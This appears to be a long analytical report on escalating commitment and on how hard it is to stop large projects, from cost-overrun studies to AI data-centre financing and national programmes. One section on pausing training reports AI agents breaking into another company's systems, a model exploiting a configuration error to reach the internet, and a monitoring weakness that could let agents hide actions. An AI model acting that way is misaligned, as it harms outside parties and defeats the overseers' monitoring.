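- People set minimum targets in advance and agreed to change policy if they missed them.
- The researchers made failure less threatening, so that a bad result would reflect less on the person who had made the choice.
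- People expected others to judge them on how they reached the decision.

Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that telling people others would judge them on the results increased their commitment. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce it. Simonson and Staw thought that general advice to be thorough might not be enough, and that people needed to be directed to the parts of the decision that mattered.

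The findings on accountability now look doubtful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to reproduce them in 2021 with closely matching materials and failed, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*. They then made people more strongly accountable and again found no effect. The other two techniques have not been tested by replication, and the evidence on one of them conflicts, since Dunegan and colleagues found that lowering the risks of failure made no difference.

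Pala and colleagues' own experiment gives some idea of how large such effects might be. Students imagined being long-serving directors of a supermarket chain who had backed a discounting strategy and could invest up to €1 million in it. After learning that the strategy was failing, they decided how much more to invest. Some first saw a list of factors affecting the business, and others saw a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how such factors affect one another.

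| Help given after the bad news | Students | Average first investment | Average second investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | 47 | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| Causal loop diagram | 31 | €760,000 | €433,000 |

Students with the diagram invested 31% less than those with no help, although the difference across all three groups fell just short of statistical significance. The diagram was not reliably better than the list. Even the students with no help cut their investment by about a fifth, so much of the reduction came from the bad news itself. Those with the diagram still put more than €400,000 into a failing strategy.

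In experiments that Boulding and colleagues published in 1997, managers had to decide whether to keep a failing new product, and better information did not help at all. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding's team concluded that managers distorted the information to fit their earlier choice. Handing the decision to somebody new and committing the manager to a stopping rule beforehand both worked better, and both relied less on the manager's judgement. However, a stopping rule can end a project that has become worth finishing. The official who promised to build the Super Collider for $5.9 billion or not at all had stated such a rule, but nobody had to obey it.

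### How managers ended or turned round software projects

In a real organisation, someone has to report the failure and someone with authority has to believe the report. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors, each about one troubled project. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants started the change of course. They sometimes ended the project and sometimes rescued it, by managing its existing resources better or changing the amount of resources it received. No single factor always worked.

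Interviewers asked auditors about twelve factors, and *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) lists seven that were stronger once de-escalation had begun. Organisations had become less tolerant of failure and more aware of the problems. They had stated limits publicly, made the criteria for success clearer, evaluated the project more regularly and more by its results, and assigned approval and evaluation to different people. However, the auditors were recalling projects whose endings they knew. Some of these changes may also have resulted from a decision to act, since a manager who has resolved to stop a project will naturally become less tolerant of its failures.

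Many auditors had seen trouble and said nothing. *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998), which draws on the same interviews, quotes one as saying that recommending the end of an executive's favourite project would "probably be career suicide". Others reported problems, and senior managers ignored them. One had never seen a company stop a system because of an internal audit report. But one audit manager persuaded colleagues that a new system could wreck the company's core operations and took the case to the board, which cancelled the project. That manager had the trust of senior executives and the support of the audit director.

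Even a chief executive may struggle to persuade others to stop a project. When the head of the London Stock Exchange wanted to end Taurus, its failing system for settling share trades, he found that senior colleagues "were fighting to find some reason to carry on". The exchange still cancelled it in 1993. Denver was able to reduce its commitment to a failing system without giving up its new airport. After the automated baggage system repeatedly failed, the mayor ordered a conventional backup in August 1994, which let the airport open the following February.

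Mähring and colleagues studied how people brought about such a change in a Danish project to build one administrative system for all the country's universities. They identified seven roles, including a messenger who brings the bad news, an exit champion who pushes for change, an exit blocker who resists it and a scapegoat who takes the blame. Having a scapegoat can make it easier to stop, because people who can blame someone else have less reason to continue. They describe a laboratory experiment in which people found it easier to withdraw when a superior took the blame, as long as the sunk cost was not too high.

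### What the stopped projects share

In each of the three large projects that ended, someone with the power to stop it had little need to defend the original choice or had been given a way to survive the loss. Most members of the House had no stake in the Texas collider. LILCO kept its business after Shoreham, and V.C. Summer's owners could blame Westinghouse. New decision-makers can make stopping easier, as the evidence on bank executives and bad loans also suggests, but LILCO's new chief executive did not stop Shoreham for years.

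The cancelled projects also needed a new decision at a particular time in order to continue. Congress had to vote money for the collider each year, and Westinghouse's bankruptcy meant that V.C. Summer's owners needed a new builder and a new price. Such decisions don't always end a project. Vogtle's owners faced the same bankruptcy and then another vote, and continued both times, and the defence department has approved most of the weapons programmes that reached a critical breach. A forced decision seems more likely to end a project when the people deciding would lose little by stopping it.

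Shoreham was stopped even though its remaining cost was low, while Sentinel continued despite a high one. Still, opponents of the collider and V.C. Summer had a strong argument because a large part of the cost could be avoided. Taxpayers and electricity customers still paid for most of the loss on the stopped projects, and they had little say over when work ended.

These cases can suggest what makes stopping possible, but they can't show how often it happens or which conditions matter most, because researchers and journalists write about them for their dramatic endings. Suppose 1,000 projects overrun badly, funders stop 100 of them, and 60 of those 100 had a new leader. To judge whether changing the leader helped, a researcher would also need to know how many of the 900 continued projects had a new leader. If 540 did, the proportion is 60% in both groups, and the new leaders made no apparent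 difference.

The Nunn-McCurdy figures come closer to a true termination rate because they count the programmes that continued as well as those that ended. But the rate of one termination for every six critical breaches applies only to American weapons programmes that overran by a set amount, under a law that makes termination the default. It also leaves out programmes that officials cancelled before a breach. An estimate for railways or power stations would need a list of every project whose cost had risen past some threshold, drawn up before anyone knew which would survive.

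## How hard AI compute buildouts are to stop

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects annual investment in data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence of about 2.8% of US GDP, compared with 2.4% for railways during the American boom of 1865 to 1890. Escalation means persisting with a failing course of action, whatever its size, and investors disagree about whether this buildout is failing.

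### Rising revenue and rising doubts

The companies that build the most have plenty of customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together put more than $210 billion into capital projects that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. Companies have also said they will spend more in 2027.

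Some investors doubt that the returns will justify the spending. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned in a note quoted by Fortune (2025) that the boom could end in a glut, with some data centres uneconomic and some owners bankrupt. Moody's, the credit rating agency, said in 2026 that the spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six large builders, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, although slower growth in search advertising contributed.

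Both a profitable expansion and an excessive one would produce these figures in the early years, because builders pay for data centres before earning anything from them. Cloud growth is also weaker evidence of lasting demand than it looks. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the big cloud companies depend on a fairly small number of AI developers, so the growth will last only if those developers can keep paying.

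### Poor returns and danger to others

A company might stop building because it expects poor returns or because its work endangers other people. The continuation rule includes poor returns directly because they reduce the company's own benefit, but it includes harm to others only if a law, a court or public pressure makes the company bear the consequences.

Suppose a company needs $5 billion to finish a data centre that will earn it $7 billion, and the models it runs there will cause other people $3 billion of expected harm. The company gains $2 billion by finishing, while society as a whole loses $1 billion. The company would continue even if it forecast perfectly and ignored what it had already spent.

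The financial and safety reasons for stopping a buildout need separate evidence. A very profitable buildout could be dangerous, and a collapse in returns would halt harmless data centres along with harmful ones. The people who can act on each reason also differ. Investors can refuse to fund a bad investment. A town can refuse permission for a building that would strain its water or power supply, but it has no say over the models later trained there.

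### Dropping a project before construction

A company that has only announced a data centre has usually spent little beyond land, design and planning fees, so it can still avoid nearly all of the cost. It can also resell the land, and it may owe nothing for stopping. Under the continuation rule, it should therefore drop the project as soon as it expects the data centre to be worth less than its full cost.

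Companies have halted AI compute buildouts fairly readily. In April 2025 Microsoft halted early plans for $1 billion of data centres in Licking County, Ohio, and kept the land. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a venture with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale, citing energy costs and uncertain regulation. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), OpenAI also declined the Nvidia chips it had arranged to use, but says it has not given up on the project.

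Several organisations have tried to count stalled projects in the United States. RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence company, found that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or authorities had blocked, at least 47 large projects in 2026. It called the figure conservative because it had looked only at the largest projects, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish article, reports that at least 75 projects met local opposition in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives second-quarter figures from Data Center Watch, a research project, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives third-quarter figures from Relae.

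| Period in 2026 | What the count includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Met local opposition | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Second quarter | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third quarter | Cancelled after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Each row uses a stricter or different definition, so the falling numbers do not mean that opposition faded. By Relae's definition, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the third quarter of 2025. Estimates of the total also vary widely. According to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026), the consultancy STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted roughly $77 billion of American investment. That is far less than the first two rows combined.

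Relae's figures, the most informative about causes, show that local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Elsewhere, utility regulators have refused grid connections to projects that could not supply their own power, and lenders have become more cautious. Most recorded cancellations therefore had little to do with builders admitting that a project would lose money.

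Total spending did not fall. The four largest builders spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*, and by late October they planned to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Higher prices for memory chips and other parts explain some of the rise. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late. A developer that loses one site can often build at another, and many announced projects were never likely to go ahead. Bernstein analysts considered only about 35% of the planned American projects credible.

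### Leases and exit clauses

Once a company has signed a contract, stopping costs money. The largest cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets, according to Moody's figures that Van Nieuwerburgh cites. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Cancelling would probably cost much less than these totals because suppliers can look for other buyers, though they could find them far more easily during a shortage than during a glut.

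Meta's lease on its Hyperion data centre lets it leave early, though doing so may be expensive. Meta sold 80% of the roughly $30 billion project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion to build it. Meta will rent the site under five successive four-year leases starting in 2029, and can give up part or all of it at each renewal. If it does, the owners will put that part up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed price.

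Suppose the guaranteed price for the whole site is $20 billion. In a healthy market, the owners might sell it for $18 billion, and Meta would pay the $2 billion difference to leave. In a glut, they might get only $8 billion, and Meta would pay $12 billion. Cancelling would therefore cost Meta the most in the conditions that would make it most want to leave.

Some other contracts make it easier to leave a troubled project by letting customers cancel if the builder delivers late. Anthropic, for example, can cancel a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. A builder that underestimated the work may therefore lose its customer just as the true cost emerges. The Concorde treaty, by contrast, held both governments to the project however late or expensive it became.

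Customers don't always leave, however, and a clause like this can also give them leverage in a renegotiation. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a data centre in Texas to serve Anthropic through its partner Fluidstack. Cipher got more time to deliver but agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overrun. The terms changed partly because Anthropic and Fluidstack had adjusted the design.

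Microsoft left a data centre project at Loughton, in Essex, which it had announced during President Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. Nscale was building the £2 billion site, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, and Microsoft was to be the main tenant. The site was originally due to open by the end of 2026, but grid officials reportedly told Nscale not to expect electricity until the 2030s. Microsoft then ended its contract without giving a reason, and neither company has publicly linked the decision to the power problem. Nscale says it is still committed to the site and is looking for another source of power, so the loss of its main tenant has not yet ended the project.

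Oracle took a milder step at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico where it is the tenant. It sent the developer a force majeure notice, which can excuse a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening. Oracle said it was not leaving, and the notice did not pause construction.

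Project Jupiter's delays came mainly from permits. The state twice refused the route of its gas pipeline, and the pipeline was delayed to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels* reports that New Mexico's supreme court also temporarily halted two permit proceedings in August, but later rejected the challenges and let the proceedings resume.

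### Half-built campuses

A half-built data centre is easier to abandon than a half-built railway, because most of its cost is equipment that the builder installs late and can move. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models at about $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power supply $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion.

The table applies the continuation rule to find the lowest value at which this campus is worth finishing or, once complete, keeping. It assumes no cancellation cost, and compares assets that are worthless to anyone else with assets that sell for half their price:

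| Stage | Cost to complete | Lowest value, nothing resold | Lowest value, half-price resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Building and power finished | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Chips installed | $0 | $0 | $4.1 billion |

An owner that could sell nothing would keep a finished campus as long as it earned anything above its running costs. If the owner could resell at half price and expected $4 billion of future profit, it should sell. A company with several campuses may not need to sell, since it can send undelivered chips to a site that is ready for them, whereas HS2 Ltd can't move a tunnel to another site.

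The halfway resale price is an assumption, and the true price depends on why the owner wants to stop. If one company has misjudged its own needs, others may pay well for a site with electricity, because a new grid connection can take years. If the whole industry has built too much, many owners will be selling at once. The building may also be hard to reuse. Texas Public Radio's *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?* reports that a five-storey data centre from 1968 in Hartford, Connecticut, stood empty for 18 years before the city began to demolish it.

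Buildouts that rely on borrowing have more points at which they could stop. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing, need new money at each stage. The head of Nebius, a neocloud, said in September 2026 that its planned capacity would need about $250 billion and that it had raised only around a fifth of that. SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to meet its contracts and has never completed a data centre.

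New lenders with no stake in the earlier spending can refuse to fund a project further. Dewatripont and Maskin thought divided finance could impose discipline in this way. Some lenders were refusing by autumn 2026. One bond issued by the neocloud CoreWeave fell to a price that implied serious doubt about repayment, and SB Energy postponed its stock market listing. American banks have started to check local support and permits before lending. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time.

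Debt can also encourage an owner to continue. Hyperion's owners borrowed about 90% of the money for it. In a similar project without Meta's guarantee, lenders would bear most of the further loss if finishing went badly, while owners who had put in 10% would keep most of the gain if it went well. Those owners might therefore want to finish a data centre that an owner using only their own money would abandon.

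### Running data centres and ageing chips

Once the chips are running, the owner is deciding whether to keep using something it has already paid for. Electricity for a 200-megawatt campus at full power would cost about $105 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. If falling prices cut the campus's revenue to $500 million a year, it would still make about $395 million a year before staff and repairs, or $2.4 billion over six years. That is far less than the $8.2 billion spent, but the owner should keep the machines running unless someone offers more than $2.4 billion for them.

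A compute buildout is much easier to reverse over a decade than over a year, because the owner must decide whether to buy new chips when the old ones need replacing. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, and its data centres seven to 40 years. An owner who expects to make $2.4 billion from another set of chips won't pay $5.6 billion for them. A railway's owner doesn't face a similar date when they must pay for two-thirds of the railway again or let it close.

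The six-year lifespan is an accounting assumption. Better chips could make old ones too expensive to run within a few years, while a shortage could keep them profitable for more than six. Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that AI chips are as safe as aircraft as loan collateral, because chips have a shorter life and their value depends heavily on how AI models develop.

The building and power supply still give existing sites an advantage. An owner who already has both pays $5.6 billion for a new set of chips, while a newcomer pays $8.2 billion for a whole campus. But newer chips may need more power and different cooling, and refitting an old building for them could use up much of that saving.

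A financial crash would be an unreliable way to reduce the danger from AI. Bankrupt owners would sell their chips, and buyers who paid little for them could run them profitably at prices that had ruined the original owners. The crash would mainly reduce the number of new data centres and delay the next round of chip purchases.

### Pausing a training run

Training a model on finished hardware is the easiest activity to interrupt. Developers save their progress as they go, so a pause wastes little of the computing already done, and they can use the chips for other work in the meantime. If a company instead left $10 billion of chips idle, it would waste about $32 million a week, with the chips' cost spread over a six-year life. The delay may matter more, especially if the company thinks a competitor will use the time to overtake it.

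OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In July, during a security evaluation, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored the work one task at a time. In an account published in August, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

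OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs had resumed by late August while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Its new security controls increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

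The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

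Anthropic interrupted a narrower part of its work. It said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations.

Danger prompted these pauses, rather than poor returns. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its agents had harmed another company, so some of the danger to others had become a risk to OpenAI itself, through legal claims and regulation. A company might be slower to pause for a risk that had not yet caused a visible incident.

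The pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt training within days, but weaker evidence that it would give up a profitable model. OpenAI decided for itself when its controls were good enough to resume. In October two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

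### Guarantees between suppliers and customers

Many of the companies in the buildout invest in each other or guarantee each other's debts. Nvidia sells chips to Nscale, Nebius and CoreWeave and has backed all three. Nvidia and OpenAI have both invested in SB Energy. SB Energy's contracts could bring in $430 billion of revenue, most of it expected to come from OpenAI.

The largest proposed guarantee was for a campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio. Nvidia considered guaranteeing up to $250 billion of the financing, which would let lenders collect from Nvidia if the project failed to pay them. By August it had reduced the amount to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

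A guarantee moves a possible loss from the lenders to the guarantor, which can make the project harder to stop. Suppose a chip supplier's customer has borrowed $20 billion from 50 lenders, and finishing its latest data centre would lose $3 billion compared with stopping. But stopping would alarm the customer's investors and bankrupt it before it could repay anyone. The lenders would be better off as a group if they covered the $3 billion, but each would prefer the others to pay, so the rescue might fail. If the supplier has guaranteed the debt, it can cover the $3 billion alone to avoid a $20 billion bill, and it might also want to protect its future chip sales.

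The guarantee thus removes some of the discipline that comes from having many lenders. Lenders with a strong guarantor also have less reason to check whether the data centre will make money. The failure of one large customer could then weaken the supplier and make it harder for its other customers to borrow, which gives the supplier another reason to postpone the failure.

Nvidia's smaller guarantee avoids part of this problem. It would cover only the first 5 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, half of the planned capacity. The companies would consider financing for the rest later, so the second half will need a new decision before it goes ahead. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the original plan had made investors nervous about Nvidia's finances. Shareholders may therefore limit how far a supplier will go to support its customers.

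### The costs that developers leave out

A deliberately low estimate helps a promoter who needs approval from a treasury or voters. AI developers often have reason to announce a very large figure instead, because it can attract suppliers and lenders and discourage rivals. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan. By November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030.

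The last two figures cover different periods, so OpenAI did not necessarily cut its plans by more than half. Still, revisions this large suggest that its announced totals were more like ambitions than budgets, and a company can abandon an ambition without writing off anything it has built.

Individual sites can still cost more than their builders planned, as the overrun clause in Cipher's contract implies. But developers have more to gain from understating costs that fall on other people, such as grid upgrades, tax breaks and demolition. Local governments weigh these costs when they decide whether to approve a data centre.

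A utility may have to strengthen the grid before a data centre opens, and it usually spreads the cost across all its customers. If the developer then cancels or builds something smaller, those customers keep paying. John Coyle, a utility regulation lawyer, guesses that only about a third of the electricity demand forecast for data centres will appear. The International Energy Agency puts the share at around 20%.

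A draft report by the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that the state recoups about 22 cents for every dollar in tax incentives it gives data centres, though it also found wider economic benefits.

Demolition is easy to leave out of cost estimates because it seems distant. Ashwin Murthy of Columbia University's Sabin Center thinks developers have an incentive to assume that a data centre will stay useful for 30 years, which makes the cost of removing it look small today. Hartford's mayor called the empty building there an almost $10 million problem for the city. Dan Diorio, who represents the industry, says companies should pay for demolition and expects well-maintained data centres to last a very long time. When asked who would pay if the owner went bankrupt, he said it would depend on the bankruptcy and the company's insurance.

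Cancelling a project can therefore cost the developer much less than it costs the public. A company will find it easier to abandon a project if electricity customers have to pay for the grid and a city has to demolish the building, and it will have had less reason to be cautious at the start. None of this proves that developers conceal costs they know about.

Some local governments are trying to stop data centre owners from leaving the clean-up to others. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to post security worth 110% of the estimated demolition cost, minus the salvage value of the equipment. A rule like this should discourage weak projects before they begin. It could also keep a struggling data centre open slightly longer, because the owner would have to pay for the clean-up after closing it.

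### Would executives build against their own judgement?

Eurasia Review's *What Does AI Say About The Hyperscalers’ Decision To Keep Building*, an opinion article from October 2026, makes the most direct claim that personal incentives drive the buildout. It suggests that chief executives would keep building even if they privately expected to lose money. Stopping would mean admitting they had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars, which would probably get them fired, whereas AI might still pay off if they continued.

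This resembles Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut's theory, in which a manager protects their reputation by hiding a failure. It also depends on executives knowing something shareholders don't. Executives may well have private information about how fully customers use the data centres and what they can afford. But shareholders see spending and revenue every quarter, so executives could not hide a large, lasting shortfall in demand for long.

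The article's other evidence is much weaker. Its author asked three chatbots what executives would do if they thought further investment had little chance of paying off and feared being fired for admitting it. All three answered that the executives would probably continue. His question included both the private doubt and the motive for hiding it, so the answers are not evidence of what any real executive believes. The author concedes that he "may have loaded the deck", and one of the chatbots, Grok, described its answer as following directly from the incentives he had given.

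Researchers could also test the incentive argument by comparing new chief executives with long-serving ones. If the argument is right, the new ones should cut spending more after similar bad news. Guenzel found a similar pattern in acquisitions, where firms held on to costly purchases mainly while the executive who had made them was still in charge. Internal forecasts would be even better evidence. If a lawsuit disclosed them, they might show that executives expected poor returns while telling shareholders the opposite.

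Mark Zuckerberg's case is a rough early test of whether chief executives keep building mainly because they fear being fired. He has little fear of dismissal because he largely controls Meta, and the article notes that he kept his job after acknowledging an $80 billion loss on the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project. If that fear were the main reason for building, he should be among the first to slow down. Instead, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October. He may believe that the data centres will be profitable, and other chief executives may believe it too. But a founder with that much control might also take risks that most of them would avoid.

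## How hard national AI programmes would be to stop

A government can keep paying for a project that private lenders would abandon, and it can call the project a matter of national survival. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order on using AI to speed up scientific research, describes a race for technological dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany, its original rival, had been defeated.

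### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a plan to spend about $90 million on the atomic bomb over the next financial year. That December Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, sent him a report that itemised $500 million of work, including full-scale plants. The final cost was more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Part of the difference came from facilities the army added later. Bush forecast the date much more accurately than the cost. He thought bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place that July.

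Very few members of Congress knew they were paying for the Manhattan Project. According to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), the money came from general army funds for engineering and production. When officials needed more, they mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee meeting in secret.

James Byrnes, a former senator who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in a memorandum on 3 March 1945 that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a working bomb. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He observed that even eminent scientists may continue a project to avoid admitting failure. He suggested a review by scientists with no connection to the project, and thought it might be possible to continue on a smaller scale. His fear of being blamed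 for waste made him more willing to cut back. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, answered similar worries that month by giving Roosevelt a list of the distinguished scientists involved, including four Nobel laureates. The list did not address Byrnes's point, because those scientists had the most reason to carry on.

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project for that reason, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

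The war with Japan is enough to explain this. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Secretary of War Stimson that its purpose was to win "the present war more quickly" and save American lives and money (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Two days later Stimson told President Truman that a bomb would probably be ready within four months, and that the United States could not expect to remain the only country able to build one (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

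The United States was then spending more than $200 million a day on the war. A bomb that ended the war ten days sooner would have repaid the Manhattan Project's entire cost, most of which the government had already spent. An official who ignored past spending would still have finished the project on military and financial grounds, and would probably have done so if it had cost half as much so far.

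Past spending may have had more influence on how officials used the bomb. In May 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, visited Byrnes to argue for restraint. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion, and asking how anyone could persuade Congress to fund more atomic research without results from the money already spent. The first remark is about justifying a sunk cost, while the second is about future budgets. Szilard wrote this account years later, and he had strongly disagreed with Byrnes. He also remembered Byrnes saying that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, and The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* mentions both motives. With the war against Japan still going on, all these motives favoured using the bomb, so it is impossible to tell how much the $2 billion mattered.

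### What a fixed goal or end date does

In 1961 President Kennedy proposed a clear goal for the Apollo programme, which was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade. That goal helped to protect the programme until NASA, the American space agency, achieved it. The government carried on after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. Apollo 11 met the goal in July 1969, and within 14 months NASA had cancelled the last three planned missions.

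The money already spent should have made the last three planned Apollo missions hard to cancel, because the government had bought their Saturn V rockets. But it still had to pay for each flight and risk another crew, and another Moon landing no longer had political value. NASA used one of the three rockets to launch the Skylab space station, and parts of the others became museum exhibits.

In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, a senior budget official, wrote to President Nixon to oppose cancelling two more Moon missions, Apollo 16 and 17. He thought NASA faced cuts mainly because its budget was one of the few the government could easily cut, not because the agency was doing badly. Nixon agreed, and both missions flew.

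Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with logic and understand ordinary language. The project was planned to last about ten years, and the ministry spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it. By the end of the 1980s, commercial computers had improved so quickly that the project's specialised machines had little future. The ministry still let the project continue to its planned end in 1992. It then made the software free and paid for a smaller two-year project to adapt it for standard computers.

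An end date made the project easier to stop because nobody had to declare it a failure. To continue at full scale, the ministry would have needed a new programme and a new budget. But the date probably also made an early stop less likely, because officials who know that a disappointing project will end in three years have little reason to fight over it now.

Unlike Apollo, a project to build highly capable AI would have no clear end point. Researchers would disagree about whether a system had reached the goal, and a government could always set a higher one. Even a clear goal would be a problem if the system itself might be dangerous, because the goal would protect the project from cancellation until that system had been built.

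### The supercomputer that Britain shelved and revived

Britain's plan for a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh is the closest recent case of a government stopping a large public computing project. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh to host an £800 million exascale machine, which can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved it, along with £500 million for other AI computing, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without setting it aside.

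The university had reportedly spent £31 million on a new wing for the machine, about 4% of the planned cost. Ministers could therefore avoid almost all the spending, and they had made no promise of their own to defend. The work was in one place, so few MPs outside the region had constituents' jobs to protect. Every mechanism of lock-in was weak, and the project stopped within weeks of a change of government.

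In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million. By then it had adopted a plan to expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. In ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends the investment by its future benefits to economic growth and Britain's standing in innovation. The earlier spending legitimately strengthened the case for reviving the project, because the university already had a suitable computer room and a large power supply, which reduced the cost of completing it. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, says those investments left it uniquely well placed to host the machine.

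EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that in September 2026 builders completed the steel frame of an extension that will raise the computer room's capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts. EPCC began seeking a supplier for the computer at the end of July, expects to announce the winner in early 2027 and plans to open the service in early 2028. Until the contract for the computer is signed, the government could still avoid what is probably the largest part of the cost.

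Stopping would nevertheless do more harm than it would have done in 2024. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body, decided to close the national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement will be ready. The centre's director, Mark Parsons, called that decision inexplicable. If ministers cancelled again, researchers would be left with neither machine. A government can make a project harder to stop by closing the alternative, even without spending more on the project.

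### The Genesis Mission

The American programme has ambitious aims but weak financial commitments. The Department of Energy leads it, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Trump's executive order provided no money, and LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that such an order cannot create new funding or legal powers. The order makes the programme subject to whatever funding Congress provides.

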